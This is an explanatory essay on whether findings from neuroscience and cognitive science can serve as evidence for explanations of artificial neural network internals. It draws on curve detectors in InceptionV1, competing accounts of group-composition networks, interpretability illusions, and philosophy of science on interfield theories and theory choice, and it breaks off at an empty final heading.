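# Whether neuroscience and cognitive science can constrain explanations of artificial neural network internals

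## What would it mean for brain science to constrain an explanation of a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units whose connection strengths are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Such networks can recognise images, write text and play games, but the people who train them usually do not know how the networks do it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the parts inside a trained network and proposing explanations of what they do. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have worked for much longer on the similar problem of how brains and minds turn sensory input into behaviour. Some researchers think that findings from these older sciences should influence which explanations of network internals we believe. Others doubt that facts about brains are of much use in explaining software.

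Much of that disagreement depends on what "having a say" means. A finding about brains might only suggest where to look inside a network. It might also be evidence for or against a claim about what is there, which is a much stronger role. The word "constraint" covers both, along with any other way a finding in one field limits belief in another.

### A curve detector, from the edges up

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories, among them a great many breeds of dog. Its units form layers. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the layer before, multiplies each output by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

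output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Activity in the earlier unit excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network labelled photographs and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times, and no one specifies what a unit should respond to.

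Ten units in layer 3b respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover the full circle of orientations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used them as the main example for a programme of interpreting networks unit by unit. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports months of work on this one family, with the closest attention to unit 3b:379. That unit's value averages about −200 before negative values are set to zero, so it fires in only 11 per cent of cases.

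The unit gets its selectivity from the layers below. The first layer of an image network responds to short edges at particular angles. Units slightly later in the network combine edges into lines and small, crude curves, and these early curve units supply most of 3b:379's input. Their weights into it form a five-by-five grid of positions. The strong weights lie along an arc in the shape of the curve, and are positive for early units tuned to roughly the same orientation as 3b:379 and negative for those tuned to the opposite orientation. The unit therefore adds up evidence for the right curve along its length and subtracts evidence for anything that bends the other way. The other members of the family have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

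This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, in one unit or in a direction across many units (a weighted mix of their activities). Here the feature is a curve at a certain orientation. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation. Here it consists of the edge and line units, the early curve units, 3b:379, and the weights between them. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by describing the parts that produce it, what they do and how they fit together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use "feature" for the part of the network that represents the property. They recommend the philosophers' terms *content* for what is represented, here the curve, and *vehicle* for what represents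 it, here the unit. The distinction is important for comparisons with brains because an animal and a network could both represent curves with vehicles that have nothing in common.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that unit 3b:379 detects curves. They generated images to excite the unit as strongly as possible, and got curves. They collected the photographs that excite it most. They tested it on artificial curves, and they rotated photographs until one unit in the family stopped responding and the next started. They read a method for detecting curves off the weights, and they checked that later units using its output detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Last, they set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of how the trained one works. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that the handmade units respond much like the trained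 ones across a range of radii and orientations.

This evidence is about as good as any in the field, but it is incomplete. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly 3b:379 responded to each. Strong responses were associated with curves, but they are rare. Over the whole range of activity, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's expected output. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and noise. That is plausible, since a closer look turned up faint curves that the labeller had missed, but some doubt remains.

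Researchers can also intervene on an internal part of the network and observe the effect. Ablation switches the part off, patching replaces its activity with activity from a different input, and steering pushes activity along a chosen direction. Suppose someone ablates 3b:379 and the circle detectors in the next layer stop responding. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, caution that such a result shows that the unit is causally relevant but leaves its causal role open. The circle detectors would also stop responding if 3b:379 detected some other property that circles happen to have.

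Units are not always this tidy, and one proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, which is enough for features that seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues introduced the term with a car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into units for dogs. In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the two people who found that circuit, withdrew the interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reporting that no later unit reads the supposedly hidden car back out. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something similar in language models, but only in the shared channel that runs between the layers,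 not in the units themselves.

### Marr's three levels

"It detects curves" and "it adds up matching tangents along an arc" are compatible explanations of 3b:379. The vision scientist David Marr gave the standard account of why in 1982, when he distinguished three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register, and they also apply to the curve detector.

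| Level | Question | Cash register | Curve detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | It adds prices | It signals a curve at one orientation, which helps later layers to recognise shapes |
| Algorithmic | By which steps, on which representations? | Add the last digits first, then carry | Add up matching tangents along an arc, subtract opposing ones |
| Implementation | In which physical parts? | Gears or silicon | Multiplications of stored weights, on a chip |

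Cognitive scientists work mostly on the upper two levels. They use behaviour, such as errors and reaction times, to infer what problem a mind is solving and by what steps. Neuroscientists start at the bottom level, with cells and their connections, and work up from recordings of activity to claims about representation.

Implementation, the bottom level, is the easy one for a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that people know essentially everything about a network's implementation, because every weight is open to inspection, but lack the algorithm. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) instead places mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level, because it deals with weights and activations. This difference in classification matters little, since a statement like "3b:379 carries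 the curve feature" could belong to either level, and both works treat the algorithm as something still to find.

The physical parts of InceptionV1 are already understood, so a fact about how a cortical cell fires does not by itself help explain the network. It can help only if the firing supports a representation or algorithm in the brain that the network might also use.

That "might" needs an argument. He and colleagues stress that the levels constrain one another. Knowing which problem a system solves reduces the number of algorithms to consider, and knowing what its parts can do reduces it further. But this is reasoning about one system described in three ways. A brain and a network are two systems, so inferring the network's algorithm from the brain's requires assuming that both solve the problem in the same way, and equal performance does not show that they do. *You Can't Fight in Here!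 This is BBS!* (2026) reports the same point from the dispute over language models as models of human language. The critics Resnik, Nair and Phillips object that a match with human behaviour at the computational level does not justify any conclusion about the levels beneath. They are criticising the use of networks to explain humans, but their objection applies equally to the use of humans to explain networks.

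### Method, hypothesis, evidence

Interpretability researchers often say that neuroscience informs their work. They can mean at least three things by it, and the differences get lost easily.

Researchers explaining a neural network may have borrowed a method from brain science. Three of the seven arguments about 3b:379 use standard techniques of visual neuroscience, including the tuning curve, a plot of how a unit's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. Such borrowing is common. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by asking which inputs produce similar activity in each, was first used on human brain data. It also describes the linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a property from a network's internal activity, as essentially equivalent to a technique from brain imaging. Using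 these methods doesn't require assuming that networks resemble brains, since a tuning curve can be plotted for any system whose response varies with its input, including a thermostat.

Researchers may borrow a hypothesis from brain science. Animal visual cortex contains cells that respond to curves, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) mentions in passing, and a researcher who knows this may look for curve units in a network. Biology is a convenient source of such hypotheses, but not a necessary one. The same article mainly describes a family of fifteen units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, and the researchers who found these units had not expected to find them.

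Researchers may instead treat a finding about brains or minds as evidence about the network. The curve cells in cortex would then be a reason to believe that 3b:379 detects curves, in addition to the seven arguments.

One way to tell which of these is happening is to imagine that the finding about brains turns out to be false. Suppose the curve cells were an artefact of bad recordings. The tuning curves for 3b:379 would be as informative as before. Someone who had looked for curve units because of those cells would have been lucky, but the units would still be there and would still pass the tests. Only someone who had counted the cells as evidence would have to become less confident. By this test, Olah and colleagues took no evidence about 3b:379 from biology. They mention the curve cells to support a more general claim, universality, the hypothesis that different networks, and perhaps brains,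 learn the same features and circuits.

### Four grades of constraint

Among those who want brain science to count, there is a further question of how much. Four answers are worth keeping apart.

On the most modest view, brain science is a source of hypotheses. A researcher who knows about curve cells in cortex might search layer 3b of a network for curve units, then judge any candidates only by tests on the network. This view is hard to object to because a bad guess will fail those tests.

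A second answer is that findings from brain science count as evidence about what a unit in the network detects. Many of the photographs that most strongly excite unit 3b:379 show clocks. On this view, the existence of curve cells in animals would be one reason among others, perhaps a slight one, to call the unit a curve detector rather than a clock detector.

Brain science might instead serve as a tie-breaker, used only when results from inside the network support two explanations equally well. For example, curve units also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, and nobody has established why. If visual cells in monkeys clearly did the same, that could support an explanation based on what curves in the world look like over one that treats the response as a by-product of how this circuit is built. If brain science counted as evidence, it would be weighed every time, and enough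 of it could outweigh a shaky result from inside the network, which a tie-breaker can never do.

The strictest answer is that an explanation of a network must agree with brain science. If an account of 3b:379 conflicted with what vision scientists accept about how people perceive curves, we would have to reject it, or at least withhold acceptance until it was revised, even if it had passed all seven tests.

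### The usual direction of comparison

Most published comparisons between brains and networks use the network to explain the brain, rather than the reverse. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), on what large AI models can do for brain science, is typical. It treats units that respond to particular concepts as a starting point for testable hypotheses about brains, and warns that a model can predict perfectly without explaining anything about mechanism.

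In this literature, experimenters show the same images to an animal and to a network, and calculate how well the network's activity predicts activity in the animal's visual cortex. They can do this without any account of what 3b:379 computes, so a high score is not by itself a reason to prefer one account of 3b:379 over another. Hu and colleagues make a related point about inferences from a network to the world. They argue that a mechanism found in a network is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world, because the network may compute differently from whatever produced its training data. The same applies to inferences from cortex to a network, since the two may also compute differently. Anyone who wants to treat a mechanism found in cortex as more than a source of hypotheses about the network has to give a reason to think that the network works the same way.

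The two directions also differ in purpose. Neuroscientists turn to networks partly because brains are so hard to access. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues remark that an investigator can read and rewrite every weight in a network and analyse billions of activations across a dataset. Using brains to study networks looks odd by comparison, because it means using a less accessible system to learn about a more accessible one. Anyone who proposes it should explain what could still be missing when the whole network is already there to examine.

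## Why is evidence from inside the network not always enough?

Researchers can inspect every weight in a network and still have two or more incompatible explanations that fit everything they have observed. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It is the main reason to look for evidence outside the network. How good a reason it is depends on whether further work on the network itself would rule out the rival explanations.

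### Two accounts of the same network

A permutation is a reordering, such as a shuffle of five cards. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of those 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two shuffles as input and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both in a row. The networks had one hidden layer of units between input and output. This task, called group composition, is about as favourable a case as the field has, because mathematicians understand permutations very well and a researcher can run the network on all 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles.

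Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and there are several ways to assign one to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation and write it ρ. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its inputs a and b, multiplies them, and gives every possible answer c a score:

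score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr (the trace) adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the matrix. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes the combined effect of a and b, so the product is the matrix that leaves the cards as they were, and the trace is as large as it can be. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, scores of this form from just two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the outputs. Discarding the rest did not harm the network's performance.

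In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. On their account, each hidden unit checks one fact about the combined shuffle, for example whether it moves the fifth card to first place. This happens exactly when the first shuffle puts the fifth card in the place from which the second shuffle takes its front card. A unit can check this by addition. The second shuffle adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the unit's input, depending on which place it takes the front card from. The first shuffle adds a number from the same list with its sign reversed, depending on where it puts the fifth card. The two numbers cancel only if the places match, so a nonzero total rules the fact out. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of a card with a place, are enough to identify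 any shuffle. The set of shuffles that share such a fact is one example of a coset.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervening. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution, but stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed both, because the contributions still cancelled. When they replaced the rule that turns negative totals into zero with one that drops the minus sign, the network's errors became even smaller. That makes sense if it matters only whether a total differs from zero, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence would look the same if the coset account were true. For instance, the number of cosets that the right answer shares with a candidate answer rises and falls with the trace in the formula above.

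### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

One of the two groups might have missed something. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the field's usual tests would pick out a single explanation even if nobody missed anything. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a logical operation whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

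Researchers often look for a circuit that still gives the right answers after they delete the rest of the network, and then interpret its units. In this network, 85 circuits passed that test with perfect accuracy. When Méloux and colleagues tried to read each unit as a logic gate, they found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

Another strategy starts from an algorithm and searches for units that match its intermediate steps. Researchers then patch those units and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. One computes "at least one input is on" and "not both are on", and requires both to be true. The other computes "only the first is on" and "only the second is on", and requires either to be true. Both achieved perfect scores, in 159 different placements within the network. They are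 different explanations because they differ on what the network computes before its answer.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations the circuit-first strategy found rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

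Some of this abundance comes from easy tasks and lenient tests. The counts fell when Méloux and colleagues made one network compute several logic gates at once, which leaves less spare capacity. Also, a circuit that can do the task alone may not be the one that does it in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. That might remove many of the 45,543, but preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

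### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

A localisation claim is a claim that a particular part of a network is responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers often support such claims by editing that part and showing that the behaviour changes. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strongly this evidence supports the claims. They used a language model with 1,024 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes to tell truthful from untruthful answers, picked the 16 heads where the probes did best, and steered those heads to make the model's answers more truthful.

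Wang and Veitch repeated this and added a control. Steering 16 heads chosen at random worked much less well than steering the 16 selected heads, and often had no noticeable effect. But the selected heads may have done better only because the steering suited them, since the methods for choosing the heads and the steering direction relied on the same statistics. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for any set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads did about as well as retraining across the whole model, and so did random heads. Editing a single head worked as well for five of 24 heads picked at random, and none of those five had scored highly on the probe. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection with truthfulness, but the success of the edit was not evidence that truthfulness is located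 in them.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar for stored facts. They located 652 facts in the language model GPT-J by testing where restoring activity brought back the right answer, then tried to overwrite each fact at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding each fact's location raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

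Researchers call it an interpretability illusion when an explanation passes its test but misdescribes the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a minimal example with three hidden units. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is normally inactive. The third carries the information from input to output. If a researcher patches along a direction that mixes the first two, the activity of the disconnected unit activates the inactive one and changes the output, just as patching the third unit would. The experiment appears to show where the network carries the information, although the network never uses that route.

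Training can produce similarly misleading results. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined methods that learn which part of a network's internal state to patch. Patching the learned part often changes the output more than patching the entire state, even though the entire state includes that part. They proved that the effects of separate parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards larger effects selects such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the same method to match the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

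### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even with a perfect test for circuits, researchers would still have to find the circuit to test. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard, even when the circuit has to work for only one input. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a time that stays manageable as the problems grow, and none exists if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

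Adolfi and colleagues' proof translates a familiar hard problem into a neural network. The problem is to decide whether a map of who knows whom contains a group of a given size in which everybody knows everybody else. Any such map can be turned into a network that has a sufficiently small circuit exactly when the group exists, so a fast general method for finding small circuits would also find such groups quickly. The networks in this proof have only four layers, so building shallow networks does not avoid the difficulty. Accepting an approximate answer does not avoid it either, because under the same assumption no fast method can guarantee a circuit within some fixed number of units of the smallest.

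These are worst-case results, so networks trained on real tasks may still have some structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, think the evidence so far is against this. They also identify easier problems that are feasible to solve, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one unit whose removal breaks the circuit. Automated methods that delete one component at a time are well suited to this problem, but the circuits they return may include many superfluous units. That helps to explain why different methods return different circuits for the same behaviour.

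Outside evidence can help mainly because an explanation can be easier to check than to find. If somebody proposes a small circuit for one input, a computer can quickly verify that it works, but finding that circuit without a hint may be infeasible. A good guess from any source can therefore be valuable even when the network is completely transparent.

### What full access makes possible

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by *Zoom In*'s lead author Chris Olah, takes the optimistic view and lists what makes his work easier than a neuroscientist's. He can access every weight and activation, an advantage Cammarata, Goh and colleagues also mention, while neuroscientists get noisy recordings and struggle even to map which cells connect. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position, so early vision in InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million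 neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. Images generated to excite a unit show what causes it to respond, not just what accompanies the response, and ablating a unit is trivial. Everyone can also study the same network, whereas an animal's neurons change and the animal eventually dies.

Adolfi and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper partly to counter this kind of optimism, since being able to observe everything does not make the search easy. Still, Olah's list is a serious reply to the illusions described above, because researchers exposed every one of them by doing more work on networks, without needing a finding about brains. Wang and Veitch used random heads and better edits, and Tanyel and Ayvaz compared a part with the whole.

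The dispute over shuffles was resolved in a similar way. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the weights and found a pattern that both earlier groups had missed. The networks use a small set of vectors (arrows in space) that each matrix permutes. The main example has five arrows, and the matrix for a shuffle rearranges them just as the shuffle rearranges five cards. Where one arrow lands therefore depends only on where one card goes. This is why units built from matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, also respond to cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Both groups had described individual units correctly but had only partly understood how the units combine. The new account also explained why networks in the original data learned one four-dimensional representation much more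 often than another of the same size. The common one needs at least 25 units, and the rare one needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues then turned each explanation into a computer program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. Such a program should be faster than trying every input, because someone who understands a network has fewer cases to check. Across 100 trained networks, their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The coset account never guaranteed more than zero. Their own account also guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and closer inspection showed that many of these did deviate from it, so they claim to understand only about half. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where the coset account could not be right, and the effects were in the same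 direction as before. Those interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak support for it.

So the dispute moved forward without help from biology, but progress depended on both the weights and the mathematics of permutations, which describes the network's task. Nobody has an equally complete theory of recognising a dog or answering a question. For those tasks, the closest substitute may be what cognitive scientists have learned about how people do them.

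### Where outside evidence could enter

Outside knowledge is easiest to use when choosing which hypotheses to test first. Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers have no systematic way of choosing candidate algorithms, and even XOR has 56 possible formulas at the depth they considered. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a search cannot discover an algorithm that nobody specified beforehand if it assumes each part performs one operation. If the right algorithm is not among the candidates, a wrong one may pass the tests, with no correct one to compare it to. More candidates can come from psychology or from a computer science textbook.

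Researchers also have to choose a level of description. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that the same behaviour can yield several circuits, depending on how the analyst searches, and that the analyst must first decide what counts as the smallest part. A description of single units and one of whole layers may both be correct, as with Marr's levels. Experience studying brains might suggest which level is worth trying, although neuroscientists' tools have sometimes failed them.

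Choosing between accounts at the same level that pass the same tests is harder. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a framework of explanatory virtues, qualities that make one explanation better than another, and agreement with brain science could be one of them. Such agreement would not help with the XOR network, because nothing known about brains favours one arrangement of logic gates among six units over another. It is more useful when animals or people perform the same task as the network and scientists already know something about how they do it.

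## On what grounds can one science be asked to agree with another?

Agreement with brain science can support an explanation of a network only if there is some general reason for one science to agree with another. Philosophers of science say that an explanation has external coherence when it fits what neighbouring sciences accept. Some of the best arguments for external coherence come from biology, where researchers in separate fields have discovered that they were studying the same thing.

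### Genes and chromosomes

At the start of the twentieth century, biologists were studying heredity in two separate ways. Geneticists bred plants and animals, recorded which traits appeared in the offspring, and explained the patterns by postulating units of inheritance, now called genes. Breeding experiments could not show where these units were. Cytologists examined cells under the microscope and suspected that the hereditary material was in the chromosomes, dark-staining bodies in the cell's nucleus, but could not tell how chromosomes produced any particular trait. *Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) describes how Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri independently noticed similarities between genes and chromosomes, and proposed in 1903 and 1904 that genes are in or on the chromosomes.

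After that, each field could correct the other. Cytologists had believed that when an animal forms eggs or sperm, the chromosomes it got from its mother stay together and separate as a set from those it got from its father. If genes are on chromosomes, the animal should then pass on either all of its mother's traits or all of its father's. Breeding experiments showed that it passes on a mixture. Cytologists looked again and found that maternal and paternal chromosomes enter the eggs and sperm at random. Geneticists, in turn, learned from cytology that some genes must travel together, because there are far fewer chromosomes than genes, and breeders did find traits that offspring tend to inherit together.

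Darden and Maull call a theory of this kind an interfield theory, because it explains how the things that two fields study are related. They list four such relations. One field may locate something that the other has postulated, or identify what it is physically made of. One field may also describe a structure whose function the other describes, or find the causes of effects that the other studies. Scientists are most likely to look for an interfield theory when two fields are explaining different aspects of the same phenomenon and one of them has a question that its own methods cannot answer.

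### Constraints on a shared mechanism

Philosophers used to describe the unity of science mainly in terms of reduction, in which scientists derive the theory of one field from the theory of another. Craver (2005), in *Beyond reduction*, argues that the fields of neuroscience instead add constraints to a shared description of one mechanism at several levels, from molecules to behaviour. Craver's later book *Explaining the Brain* describes the result as a mosaic. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, each theory in the mosaic limits the mechanisms that the others can include, but none has to reduce tightly to another.

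A constraint, in Craver's sense, is a finding that changes which mechanisms are plausible explanations of a behaviour. A finding may rule out some mechanisms, or it may only change how probable each one is. For example, a process that takes a full second cannot explain a response that an animal makes in half a second. Findings about the size, location and connections of parts can rule out mechanisms in the same way.

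Miłkowski (2016), in *Integrating cognitive (neuro)science using mechanisms*, warns that two theories can be compatible without constraining each other. His example involves mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform a similar one. A 2006 brain-imaging study found activity related to sexual preference in a region that supposedly contains such cells in humans, and the researchers linked mirror neurons to sexual orientation. Miłkowski objects that watching any action should activate these neurons, so they cannot explain why a person responds to one sex and not the other. The two ideas are consistent, but neither narrows the possibilities for the other. An account of an artificial network could likewise be consistent with neuroscience without being constrained by it.

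Kaplan and Craver proposed a much stricter standard in 2011, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, which *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* (Weiskopf, 2016) quotes in full. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. Good predictions are not enough, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, to use an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Similarly, a psychologist's model with a short-term memory store may correctly predict what people forget, but under the mapping requirement it explains their forgetting only if something in the brain does the storing. Cao and Yamins have since revised this requirement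 with neural networks in mind.

### How several fields narrowed a mechanism of memory

Craver's main example is how animals remember places. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a memory might form when two neurons are active at the same time and the synapse, the connection between them, strengthens as a result. In 1973 neuroscientists described a lasting increase in the strength of synapses, now known as long-term potentiation (LTP), in a brain region called the hippocampus. There was already some reason to connect this region with memory, because the patient Henry Molaison could not remember new events after surgeons removed part of his hippocampus, although they had also removed neighbouring tissue.

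Research on the chemistry of these synapses found a process that fits Hebb's idea. The sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to NMDA receptors on the receiving cell. Magnesium ions block the channel in each receptor unless the receiving cell is already active. Calcium can therefore enter only when both cells are active, and it sets off the chemical changes that strengthen the synapse. This explains how LTP could store a memory, but it doesn't show whether animals use it to do so. In *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, Craver (2002) describes three kinds of experiment that bear on that question.

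In the first kind of experiment, researchers have an animal use its memory and record what happens in its brain. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus of rats in a maze and found "place cells", neurons that fire when the rat is at a particular spot and facing a particular way. Later teams recorded from 70 to 150 cells at once and could predict a rat's path from the recordings. But the firing might accompany navigation without causing it, since some other part of the brain might cause both.

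The second kind addresses this by interfering with a component. In 1996 researchers bred mice that lacked the gene for a part of the NMDA receptor in one region of the hippocampus. Under normal conditions the affected synapses showed no LTP. The mice's place cells responded to larger and less sharply defined areas. In a pool with a hidden platform, these mice swam at random, while normal mice soon learned to swim straight to the platform. This strongly suggests that the hippocampus plays a part in navigation, but deleting a gene may damage cells in other ways, which could also make a mouse navigate poorly.

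So in 1999 a third group tried to improve the mechanism. They gave adult mice more of a receptor component that is common in young mice. More current flowed through the receptors, LTP came to resemble that of young animals, and the mice learned faster and remembered for longer. General damage is unlikely to have caused these improvements. By then the hypothesis had support from psychology, anatomy, electrical recording and genetics, each with different weaknesses.

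Craver reports that there is no consensus about how long-term potentiation (LTP) works, and Miłkowski cites a 2004 review which concluded that it works differently at different synapses and so is not a single phenomenon. Sullivan (2008), in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, sees the variety of laboratory procedures as a problem for any account of how neuroscience fits together, including Craver's. If two laboratories use the name LTP for different processes, a finding about one may not constrain theories of the other.

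### Turning agreement into a standard

These cases show that agreement between fields can be valuable, but they do not settle how much it should count when scientists choose between theories. In an essay from the 1970s, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn lists five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). A consistent theory should be free of internal contradiction and agree with "other currently accepted theories" about related aspects of nature. The five criteria often conflict, and Kuhn does not offer a formula for combining them. Scientists can also reasonably differ over how to apply each one.

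The philosopher Paul Thagard tried to make the weighing explicit. His theory of explanatory coherence, which Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, introduced, treats hypotheses and observations as items to accept or reject. Two items that support each other have a positive link, and a decision satisfies that link if it accepts both or rejects both. Two that conflict have a negative link, which a decision satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Every link has a weight. As Miłkowski sets out the problem, the best decision is the one with the largest total:

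W = sum of the weights of all satisfied links

Take the curve unit 3b:379 from InceptionV1 and suppose that there are two rival hypotheses, that it detects curves and that it detects clocks. Give the conflict between them a weight of 6. Its responses to artificial curves support the first with a weight of 5, and the clocks among its favourite photographs support the second with a weight of 3. Now add an imaginary finding about brains that favours clocks. If we accept all the observations, the totals are:

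| Decision | No brain finding | Brain finding, weight 1 | Brain finding, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves, not clocks | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Clocks, not curves | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Both | 8 | 9 | 11 |

With a weight of 1, the brain finding doesn't change the decision, but with a weight of 3, it reverses the decision. The decision therefore depends on the weight, and the calculation provides no way to choose it. Finding the best decision is also NP-complete in general, so researchers have to use approximations when there are many hypotheses and observations.

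Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Kuhn's criteria for interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations*, but their definition of consistency is narrower than his. An explanation E is inconsistent only if a contradiction follows from E itself. An account of 3b:379 that conflicted with everything known about vision would pass. Outside knowledge enters their framework elsewhere, through a quantity called the prior:

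Prior(E) = P(E | B)

The vertical bar means "given". The prior is the probability of the explanation given the background theory B, before anyone considers the data the explanation is meant to fit. Let E be the claim that 3b:379 detects curves, and suppose B includes the fact that some cells in animals' visual cortex respond to curves. That fact alone doesn't change the prior, because it implies nothing about networks. To raise the prior, B must also include a reason to expect a network trained on photographs to learn to represent what visual cortex represents.

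Even that would support only the claim that the unit detects curves, not an account of how it does so. To explain how, B would need an account of how the cortical cells detect curves and a reason to think that networks tend to use the same steps.

The background theory has a second role in the framework, as a check on excuses. Suppose that an explanation fails to fit some observation and someone rescues it with an extra hypothesis H. Following the philosopher Samuel Schindler, Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how ad hoc the rescue is:

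Adhoc = P(H) − P(H | E, B)

The result is positive if the original explanation and the background theory together make H less likely than it is on its own. For example, someone might propose that the curve units' puzzling response to lines at right angles to the curve is a normal part of detecting curves. If H has a probability of 0.2 on its own and 0.1 given E and B, the proposal scores 0.1 and looks ad hoc. If curve cells in animals also responded to such lines, and B gave us reason to expect networks to resemble animals here, the second probability might rise to 0.3, making the score −0.1. The proposal would then no longer be ad hoc.

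Kuhn's criterion and the prior can lead to the same verdict, since a conflict with accepted theory will usually lower the prior if B includes that theory. The prior has the advantage that anyone who uses it has to state why a fact about brains is relevant to a network, which Kuhn's phrase about related aspects of nature doesn't require.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a property of explanations as a virtue only if it is a reliable sign of truth. The test is useful because, as *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* warns, talk of "values" and "virtues" can suggest that scientists may choose their criteria as they please. Agreement with an accepted theory passes the test only if the theory is true or nearly true and has some bearing on what we want to explain.

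### When the accepted theory is wrong

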